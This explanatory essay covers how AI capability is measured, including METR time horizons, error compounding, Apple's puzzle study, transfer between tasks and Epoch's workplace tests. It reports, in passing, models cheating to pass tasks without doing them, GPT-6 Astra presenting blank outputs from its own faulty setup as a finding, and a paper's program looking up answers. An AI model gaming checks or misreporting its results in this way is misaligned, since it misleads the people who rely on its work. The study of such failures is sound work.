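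Estimates of any one model's horizon are very uncertain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The intervals became so wide because the tests had too few hard tasks. To locate a horizon, testers need both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. As the newsletter Understanding AI explains, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. The larger set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest.

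The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any individual model's horizon. If METR's tasks are easier than they look, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, and the doubling time hardly changes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But an error as large as the usual difference between people could multiply or divide each horizon by 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

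If METR's staff overestimate how long the longest tasks take people, the trend would look steeper than it is, because only the newest models can do those tasks and their results would be inflated the most. The January list includes this as a reason to be careful when estimating how much progress sped up in 2025.

A horizon measured on software is also a poor guide to other kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models' vision is poor. At that ratio, an agent with a 4-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 2.4 to 6 minutes for such computer use. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

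Sometimes the method doesn't work at all. SWE-Lancer is a set of freelance programming jobs with the prices that clients paid. A higher price should usually mean more hours of work, yet OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and how often a model succeeded. METR's author writes that he still doesn't know why. A horizon can't be estimated without a scale along which success falls, because there is no curve to fit.

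Models can also distort the measure by cheating, so METR checks their runs for tricks that earn a pass without doing the task.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) challenges extrapolations from METR's data by comparing them with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

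Part of the gap arises because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and office work often has neither. The gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, and four months is a short time to measure growth. But a firm that planned its staffing around the extrapolated figures could be wrong by a factor of 30, so it needs to measure the horizon on its own work.

### What a doubling is worth

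On METR's chart, raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both multiply it by ten. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether these steps are equally hard for AI systems. They used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 systems to estimate each task's difficulty, based on which systems failed it. They then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes people, without assuming a straight-line relationship.

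Over most of the range, the difficulty of a task for the machines rose in a nearly straight line with the time it took people, but between 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rose at all. A system that could do the shortest tasks in that stretch could therefore do many of the others too, and the step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's formula assumes a straight line. When Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend, their predictions improved on tasks they had left out of the fit. The improvement mattered most for older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the line could have other flat or steep stretches beyond the 30 hours that METR's tasks then covered. Horizons may seem to stall at a steep stretch while systems keep improving at the same rate, and a small improvement may look like a breakthrough at a flat one.

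Measuring how much better one system is than another requires an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts, as a rise of one degree does on a thermometer. It isn't obvious that hours, which are an interval scale for time, are also one for ability. METR's maintainers fixed bugs up to 18 times as fast as the contractors, but few people would call them 18 times as capable.

Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had one of about 12. If we measure ability in hours, that 7-hour gain is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. If we count doublings instead, the same gain is only about 1.3 doublings and looks like an ordinary upgrade. We can't tell from the data which way of counting measures ability.

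A chart of time horizons can show that models now do tasks they used to fail, and roughly how long those tasks take people, which is all the firm with the bugs needs to know. It can't settle whether AI is improving "exponentially" in general.

### How errors compound

A simple argument suggests that success should fall quickly on long tasks. If a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *q*, and a single mistake ruins the result, then

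chance of success = qⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it completes them about 90% of the time.

By the same formula, a small improvement per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks an agent can do. An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has a one-half chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, while at 99.9% it has the same chance on a task of about 690. On a test of single steps, its score would rise by less than one percentage point, even though it could now do tasks ten times as long.

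Multiplying the success rates of the steps to estimate success on a long task assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. A programmer who makes an error in a hundred lines of code usually sees an error message and fixes the mistake. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If it also catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and its chance of success rises to 90%.

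Agents have become better at moving on from actions that don't work. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later reasoning model, by what went wrong. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with only 2 for o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The two sets aren't quite comparable, because o1 failed on harder tasks than GPT-4 did.

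Repair can also fail when a mistake produces no error message. The mistake may spoil everything built on it, and the agent may not find out until the end, if at all. In a deep task, the agent has to keep reading output, so it has more chances to notice that something is wrong, but an early mistake can also spoil more later steps.

The formula also assumes that every step is equally risky, but GPT-5's results suggest otherwise. If its failures had been random and spread evenly over the steps, it would have had mixed results on most tasks near its horizon. Instead, it always succeeded or always failed on about two thirds of them. Where it always failed, the task probably required something specific that it couldn't do, so greater care at every step wouldn't help.

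### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested the best reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. Beyond a certain difficulty, the models seemed unable to solve them. In the best-known puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

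"The Illusion of Thinking" tested pairs of similar models on each puzzle, one that reasoned at length before answering and one that didn't. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain difficulty, both kinds scored zero. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped.

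Compounding errors would partly explain this sudden collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The collapse therefore doesn't prove that the models couldn't reason, though many readers thought it did. The table shows the chance of a perfect list of moves if the chance of getting each move right stays the same.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
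| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Almost 0% | 36% |

In the third column, success drops from 73% with five disks to almost nothing with ten, though the solver is just as reliable on each move. A chart of success against the number of disks would make it look as if the solver had suddenly lost its ability.

A constant error rate per move doesn't explain every failure, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. So the number of moves was a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles. The Apple researchers suspected that the models had seen few large river-crossing puzzles in training, which fits what McCoy and colleagues found with rare ciphers.

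Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Anthropic's Claude Opus. He made two main objections. One was that the models had to write out thousands of moves and sometimes cut the list short with a note that the pattern continued. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one that worked. The other was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat that holds three people, nobody can get six or more pairs across under the rules, but the experiment had marked the models wrong for failing to do it.

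The second objection is decisive for those puzzles. The first is only partly right. If a move takes about ten tokens, listing the moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000 that Apple allowed, and the models failed with fewer disks than that. Asking for a program also changes the task, because writing one doesn't require keeping track of a thousand moves. And since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, a model may have seen the program many times.

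Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles a few weeks later, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that the length of the answer no longer mattered, and the models still had trouble at around eight disks. When they used only river-crossing puzzles that had a solution, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. Apple's experiment had therefore found a real weakness on the Tower of Hanoi, but its river-crossing result came from the experimenters' mistake of including puzzles that had no solution.

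In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson and colleagues overcame the weakness without a stronger model. They split the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into single moves. For each move, they asked a small model several times and kept the answer that was clearly ahead in the vote. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

Suppose each answer is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent. At least two out of three answers will then be wrong only about 0.03% of the time, so voting raises the chance of getting 100 moves right from 37% to 97%. But the prompt included the method for choosing each move, so the result shows that a system can carry out a known method for a very long time. Voting wouldn't help a model that couldn't work out what to do, since most of its votes would be wrong.

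Apple tested models from early 2025, so the result doesn't establish a limit on current ones. The result is still useful to anyone who sees an AI system's scores collapse on harder tasks. They can first check that the hard tasks have solutions and that the answers fit within the length limit, then redraw the chart with the number of steps along the bottom. If the drop becomes gradual, the system may only need a way to catch its errors.

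### From easy training to hard tests

Developers often have many easy problems with known answers and few hard ones, so it would help if training a model on the easy ones also improved it on the hard ones. Kordi and colleagues tested whether it does in the 2025 study that ranked questions by how thousands of models had answered them. They grouped the questions by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on all the others.

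Training on either easy or hard questions did not consistently improve performance across the whole range of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues recommend training and testing models on questions of varied difficulty.

Huang and colleagues had a more encouraging result in one case, where they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on records of stronger models working through the team's deep terminal tasks. The small model improved on two existing sets of terminal tasks. But it was also copying better models, so the improvement may not have come from the depth of the tasks.

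The firm therefore needs to run a new test for each new version of the agent. If the developer has trained it on thousands of short bugs, its score on short bugs may rise while its score on day-long bugs stays the same. The curve would then be steeper, and a forecast that uses the old value of *b* would be too optimistic about long bugs.

### Checking the next level

The firm can now use its curve to predict success on longer bugs. Suppose it has tested the agent on bugs of up to 4 hours and found a horizon of 4 hours. With so few bugs it can't know *b* exactly, and *b* might be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. For an 8-hour bug, one doubling past the horizon, those values predict 40% and 31% success, which is close enough for planning. For a 64-hour bug, they predict 17% and 4%. Even if the curve keeps its shape, the further the firm extrapolates, the more its prediction depends on the uncertain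 value of *b*.

The firm should therefore test the agent next on 8-hour bugs that neither the agent nor its developer can have seen. METR keeps most of its tasks private for the same reason. The firm could use bugs from its recent records, as long as the fixes were never public.

With *b* at 0.6, the predicted success rate is 35%, so the agent should fix about 7 of 20 fresh bugs, though chance could easily make that 4 or 10. If the curve were right, the agent would fix one or none in only about two of every thousand such tests, so a result that bad would mean that something changes between 4 and 8 hours.

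The managers should then read the failed runs before deciding that the agent has reached its limit. It may have hit a spending cap that it never reached on short bugs, or some of the bugs may be impossible to fix with the files it was given. The managers can correct either problem and test again with new bugs. If the agent fixes six or seven, they can add the results to the curve and try 16-hour bugs next.

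## How to test whether an ability carries over to other kinds of work

An agent that can fix a bug that would take a person 16 hours may still be bad at talking to the customer who reported it. These are different kinds of work, so a curve fitted to results on bug fixes can't predict how well the agent will talk to customers.

Suppose a company runs pension schemes for 60 employers and uses an AI model to check its actuaries' calculations. The model has caught nearly every error for a year. The company now wants it to write the annual reports that tell each scheme's trustees how their scheme is doing. It can find out whether the model is good enough in four steps:

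1. List what a report needs, including things nobody would think to put in the instructions.
2. Mark the needs that the checking work has already tested.
3. Measure the model on the others, using real files.
4. Grade the results by the standard the company applies to its own staff.

| What a report needs | Already tested? | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calculations | Yes | Spot checks |
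| The right figures from many files | No, staff supplied the figures | Leave an outdated file among the current ones |
| Warnings about problems nobody mentioned | No | Use a past year in which a problem came up |
| A sensible choice of what to include | No | Ask an experienced colleague what is missing or unnecessary |
| Clear explanations for non-specialists | No | Ask trustees what they learnt |
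| Questions when something is unclear | No | Remove a fact and see whether the model asks or invents it |

A year of excellent checking is evidence about the first row only.

Unstated needs are easy to leave off the list. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a tax-work benchmark from a company that sells training data, includes a client called Anna. She moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wanted to know whether October 2026 or January 2027 would be the better time to sell. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But an owner must usually have lived in the property for two of the five years before the sale, so Anna would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past August 2027. The agent didn't mention this deadline, but it would still have received full marks on a test that checked only the answer to her question.

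The list also changes as a model takes over parts of the work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho gives the example of a podcast. If a model becomes better than the staff at preparing questions for a guest, the hard part of the job will be asking good follow-up questions. Ho warns that people often don't know about such obstacles until they run into them.

### The general factor

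Models that are excellent at mathematics are usually good at other things too, so the pension company may hope to skip most of this testing. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests and found that models that scored high on one test tended to score high on the rest. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single combination of benchmark scores accounted for about 80% of the variation between models. Statisticians call such a quantity a general factor.

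In the simplest version, each model has one general ability, *g*, and its score on test *j* is

score_j = λ_j × g + s_j,

where the loading λ_j is how strongly the test depends on *g*, and s_j is a part that affects only that test. If we measure scores and *g* in standard deviations from the average model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose mathematics has a loading of 0.9 and programming has one of 0.89. They then have a correlation of 0.8. If report writing has a loading of only one third, its correlation with mathematics is 0.3.

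For a model that is *x* standard deviations above average on one test, the best guess for the other is

r × x, give or take √(1 − r²),

where *r* is the correlation. About two thirds of models fall within the "give or take". The table applies this to a model that is 2 standard deviations above average on mathematics, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | Best guess elsewhere | Give or take | Chance of being above average | Chance of being at least 2 up there too |
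|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 99.6% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 74% | 7% |

If the correlation between scores in mathematics and scores in the other work is 0.8, a model that is outstanding at mathematics will almost certainly be better than average at the other work, but it has only a one in four chance of being equally outstanding there. If the correlation is 0.3, the mathematics score is little help in predicting how well the model will do at the other work.

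Nobody knows the loading of writing reports for pension trustees, because nobody has tested hundreds of models on it. The published correlations come from benchmarks, and Understanding AI notes that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks, unlike much of what people do at work.

The general factor also compares models only with one another. If the average model writes terrible reports, a model that is 1.6 standard deviations better than average at writing them may still produce reports too poor to show a trustee.

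Correlations also shrink when all the models being compared are good. If the spread of mathematics scores among the leading models is a fraction *u* of the spread among all models, a correlation of *r* becomes

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Suppose a general factor has a correlation (*r*) of 0.8 with performance on some kind of work across all models. If the standard deviation of factor scores among leading models is 0.3 times that among all models (*u* = 0.3), the correlation among leading models is only about 0.37. A general factor can therefore reliably separate a leading model from a weak one but be little help in choosing between two leading models, which is the choice most companies face.

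The factor also doesn't prove that models have one general ability. A developer with more money can train a bigger model on more mathematics and more code, so both scores may rise without either skill helping the other. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects something like intelligence or just how much the models have learnt. Either way, the pension company can reasonably use a general score to decide which models to try first.

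### What targeted training does to the prediction

The formula assumes that a model got its mathematics score in the usual way. Suppose a developer gives a model a lot of extra training in mathematics, which raises its score there from 1 standard deviation above average to 2, and nothing else changes. With a correlation of 0.8, the formula now predicts a score of 1.6 on other work. The right prediction is still 0.8, because the training raised the part of the score that is specific to mathematics.

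Developers train heavily on mathematics and programming, so uneven scores across subjects are a real possibility. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, and Epoch AI also calculates separate versions for particular subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score at the time, 166, and a record 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167, although Fable's overall score was only 164. Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores differed by six points, while its overall score was four points above that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

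A firm that chose its programming agent by mathematics scores would have picked the weaker programmer. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a similar profile on a different test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but called it bad at software engineering. We can't tell from these results why the scores differ. OpenAI may have put more effort into mathematics, or Anthropic may have put more into software.

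Experiments that change only the training are better evidence about whether an ability carries over. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues first tested more than 20 reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, planning, programming and following instructions. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics had improved little at other tasks. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at other tasks, while those trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, kept their other abilities and improved at several of them.

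So there is no single answer to whether mathematics training transfers, even for one model and one set of problems. The experiment used a small model, and most of its other tests had answers that are easy to check, so it is weak evidence about anything like a trustees' report.

Transfer can also appear where few people would expect it. Robots did very badly at the awkward handling tasks in *RoboWits*. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude Fable 5.2 has become substantially better at controlling physical robots, including on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 beat the other leading models and most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Its training may well have included related material, such as code for robots, so we can't tell how different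 these tasks were from what it had already learned, but the results show that a language model can be useful for controlling a robot arm.

A good way to measure transfer is to test a model on a close relative of a familiar task. *Slay the Spire* is a strategy game in which players build a deck of cards. It came out nearly a decade ago, so models have read a lot about it. Epoch researchers therefore also tried models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report these results at each game's hardest setting:

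| | Original | Sequel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% of runs won | 35% |
| Top human players (estimated) | 85% | 95% |

The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so Astra's higher score doesn't mean it plays the sequel better. But compared with the best human players, it did no worse on the game it knew less about, which suggests it wasn't just relying on published advice. The pension company could run a similar test by giving the model one report in the usual format and one for a scheme with unusual rules.

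### Why people guess wrong about transfer

We judge other people's abilities from very little evidence, and it usually works because we have met thousands of people and have a good idea of which abilities go together in them. Somebody who can solve a differential equation, for example, can almost certainly work out a tip in a restaurant. Machines may combine abilities differently, as Brooks warned with his example of a photograph of people playing Frisbee.

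Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan measured these expectations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 kinds of task. In each, a person learned how a respondent had done on one question and predicted how the same respondent would do on another. People's expectations followed consistent patterns, but the models often didn't perform as expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to use them for.

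To see how that can happen, suppose people trust a weak model with only 20 out of 100 questions, because they have seen it make silly mistakes, and it gets 19 right. They trust a strong model with 80, and it gets 72 right. If a correct answer is worth $1 and a mistake costs $10, the weak model earns $9 and the strong one loses $8. The strong model is far more useful to somebody who knows when to rely on it, but people impressed by its answers rely on it too often.

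The models in that study are old, but the same mechanism would apply to better models if people couldn't predict their mistakes.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. Teachers can check whether a student understands a concept with a few questions, because people misunderstand concepts in a few familiar ways. If models misunderstand them in other ways, the same questions may not catch it. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and about 94% of the definitions were correct. They then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly. When deciding whether something was an example of a concept, the models scored 0.55 on a scale where 0 means no mistakes and 1 means no better than guessing. In one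 case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme.

Current models rarely fail at anything as simple as a rhyme, but they still make similar mistakes in research. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 AI agents, run by 35 laboratories and mostly based on Claude models, wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. In 552 of the abstracts, the agents reported finding no effect, and in 68% of those they treated the missing evidence as proof that no effect existed. This error is well known in statistics, and any leading model can presumably explain why it is a mistake, so testing the agents with a statistics exam would probably not have revealed the problem.

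The remaining weaknesses may be harder to notice than the old ones. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks Fable 5.2 comes close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, a standard that leaves out most actual jobs. It still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but Mollick says these gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer come from simple errors or made-up facts. Employers can't easily guard against a weakness that even experienced users struggle to describe, so they have to watch the model do the work.

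### Epoch's tests of its own work

In February 2026, Ho tried AI systems on three tasks from his own job and asked whether he would use each result. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive web page for an economic model, but many of the page's predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data he gave it. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, the article still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. Finally, he asked agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs onto two websites, a tedious job that takes him about two hours. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

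Ho expected AI to complete the web page task before the article task, even though he finds the article much easier. He thought AI had a 5% to 10% chance of succeeding at each task by the end of the year.

Epoch then turned this into a larger test, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Six models did 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without help. Graders scored the results against a list of the qualities Epoch expects from its staff, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

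Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first in October at 65%. They did best at well-defined work such as programming and data analysis. In one of the worst errors, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them such short outputs that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. Some of the 936 agents made the same mistake when they plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. In a design task, Fable produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style, whereas an Epoch designer had drawn a clean one.

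A score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work was usable. Suppose ten reports each get one point in ten wrong. They score 90% on average, but the company may not be able to send out any of them. The average is also 90% if nine reports are perfect and one is blank, but then nine are usable. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it. But they had removed one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets those right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that job.

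*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six more recent models. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The month before, Mantell and Stewart had put GPT-6 Astra three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two tied on the work tasks.

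We should expect this if a general score can't reliably separate the leading models, but it isn't strong evidence that the score can't. There were few tasks, and one bad result can move a model's average by many points. Epoch is also a single organisation with particular tastes in charts and prose. Another employer might rank the models differently, so employers have good reason to run their own tests.

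### Judgement in research

Several groups have tested models on research tasks where the model must decide what is worth doing. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents could already rebuild complex programs without seeing the original code, which would take people weeks. They were significantly weaker on tasks that required strategic judgement or anticipating what an opponent would do. Researchers can check a rebuilt program against the original, but they have nothing comparable for judging whether a strategy is good.

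METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind from AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's staff to score. In another, they rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, but also that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two statements seem to conflict. Perhaps a design can be competent enough to pass but useless to researchers who already have better ones, or perhaps the first statement covers only some of the models. Either way, the models improved a good deal in a year. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

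The results in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) are much more favourable. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model decided what to try and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. For each problem, they compared the model's work with the best attempt by any of 24 experts they had recruited. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, so it needed about 43% as much to get equally far. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, when it would have been roughly a quarter of the best experts'.

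That is an impressive result in an area where many people expected machines to stay weak. Choosing good experiments is a large part of what researchers mean by taste. But *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports an early answer of "No" from another Epoch test, so being good at choosing experiments evidently doesn't mean being able to do all of AI R&D.

The experiment with 936 agents points the same way on new ideas, though less clearly than its comparison with published papers suggests. Its researchers compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning (how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones) with 166 papers by people on the same subject. They found that 90% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, but only 20% of the agents' studies did. However, the human papers had all been accepted by major conferences, which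 select for novelty, while the agents' studies had gone through no such selection. Compared with ordinary preprints, the agents' studies scored only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale and about 2 points higher for rigour. The advantage in rigour came mostly from one laboratory with a strict procedure for repeating results.

### Why these results can all be true

For OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) took tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and found that the best models nearly matched experts. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 matched them soon afterwards. But much newer models failed all of Epoch's work tasks. The tests differ in what people specified, who graded the work and which parts of the work the model didn't have to do.

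| Test | What people specified | How they graded it | What the model was spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | The task and the files it needs | Experts compared it with a professional's work | Finding out what the client wants |
| TasteVal | The research problem | Computing power used, against the best expert attempt | Choosing the problem and running the experiments |
| Epoch's work tests | A job and a new employee's information | Staff applied their own standard | Finding the job, but little of the work itself |
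| METR's test design | The kind of product wanted | METR's researchers judged it | Deciding what kind of product to make |

TasteVal measures efficiency, which requires a way to measure progress, so Opus can tell from each experiment whether it is getting closer to the goal and adjust its approach. But somebody designing a new test for METR has to guess what METR's researchers would find useful, and learns whether the guess was right only when they read the proposal.

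A model can choose excellent experiments and still write a bad paper about them, so it also matters which parts of the work the model does in a test. TasteVal used the same coding agent throughout, which isolates the choice of experiments well but means that the model never had to notice that its own code was broken. Astra made that kind of mistake in Epoch's pilot experiment. The experiment was sensible, but Astra mistook a fault in the setup for a finding.

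The studies also compare models with different groups of people. Beating the best attempt by recruited experts is demanding, but those experts may have been new to the problems, as were the contractors who took many times as long as METR's own programmers. Epoch compared the models with employees who do these jobs regularly. Efficiency is also relative, so a model can use less than half the computing power that an expert uses even if neither produces publishable work.

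The pension company can use the same questions for any test a salesperson shows it. If the model got a complete brief and all the right files, the result is good evidence about calculations and drafting, but poor evidence about reports for which somebody has to find the files and work out what went wrong that year.

### Grading as an employer would

The Remote Labor Index is the clearest example of how the standard for judging work affects the results. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* points out that this benchmark uses real freelance projects, while experts devised the tasks in GDPval. Semafor's *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* reports that 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects, at about the time models were approaching experts on GDPval. By mid-2026, the best result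 was still under 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. Mowshowitz describes a large gain for Fable 5.2 in November, so that figure is out of date.

Different standards explain only part of the gap between the benchmarks. The freelance projects included product design and games, which need quite different skills from those used to produce office documents and spreadsheets. But whether a client would accept the work is still the right question for anyone who has clients.

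The evidence is mostly against using another AI model to grade work that requires judgement, even though it would save people from reading 20 long reports. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers, and automated graders agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model that he trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models, so a grader can learn an expert's taste if enough experts supply examples. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the test's setup can produce very different verdicts.

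The journal that some of the 936 agents founded shows when AI graders work well. Its referees read only the text of each paper. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. By the measure of a verifier's quality from the section on feedback, that gives

J = 1 − 5/16 − 10/16 = 1/16,

which is barely better than rejecting papers at random. When the journal's AI editor read the code of three papers instead, it found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program looked up the answers it was supposed to work out. So the pension company can let a model check whether the figures in a report match the files, and should leave it to people to decide whether the report is any good.

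The company could take 20 schemes whose reports its staff have already written, have the model write its own reports from the same files, and remove the names. An experienced manager then reads all 40 reports and decides whether to send each one. Including the staff's reports helps the manager apply the usual standard, because a manager who knows that a machine wrote something may be stricter or more lenient than usual. If the manager would send 18 of the staff's reports and 9 of the model's, the model is well below the standard, even if its average score on a list of criteria is respectable.

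A model below the standard can still save time. Suppose a member of staff needs 10 hours to write a report and 3 to check one. If a fraction *p* of the model's reports are good enough and staff rewrite the rest from scratch, the average time per report is

3 + (1 − p) × 10 hours.

If 9 of the 20 reports are acceptable, that is 8.5 hours, a modest saving. If fewer than 30% are acceptable, the company would do better to write every report itself. Even if all 20 are acceptable, the model's true failure rate could be as high as 14%, so the company shouldn't stop checking yet.

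The calculation assumes that the person checking finds every fault. Omissions like Anna's missing deadline are easy to overlook because everything on the page is correct. Before reading the report, the person checking should therefore write down what it ought to contain, based on the scheme's files and the list of what a report needs.
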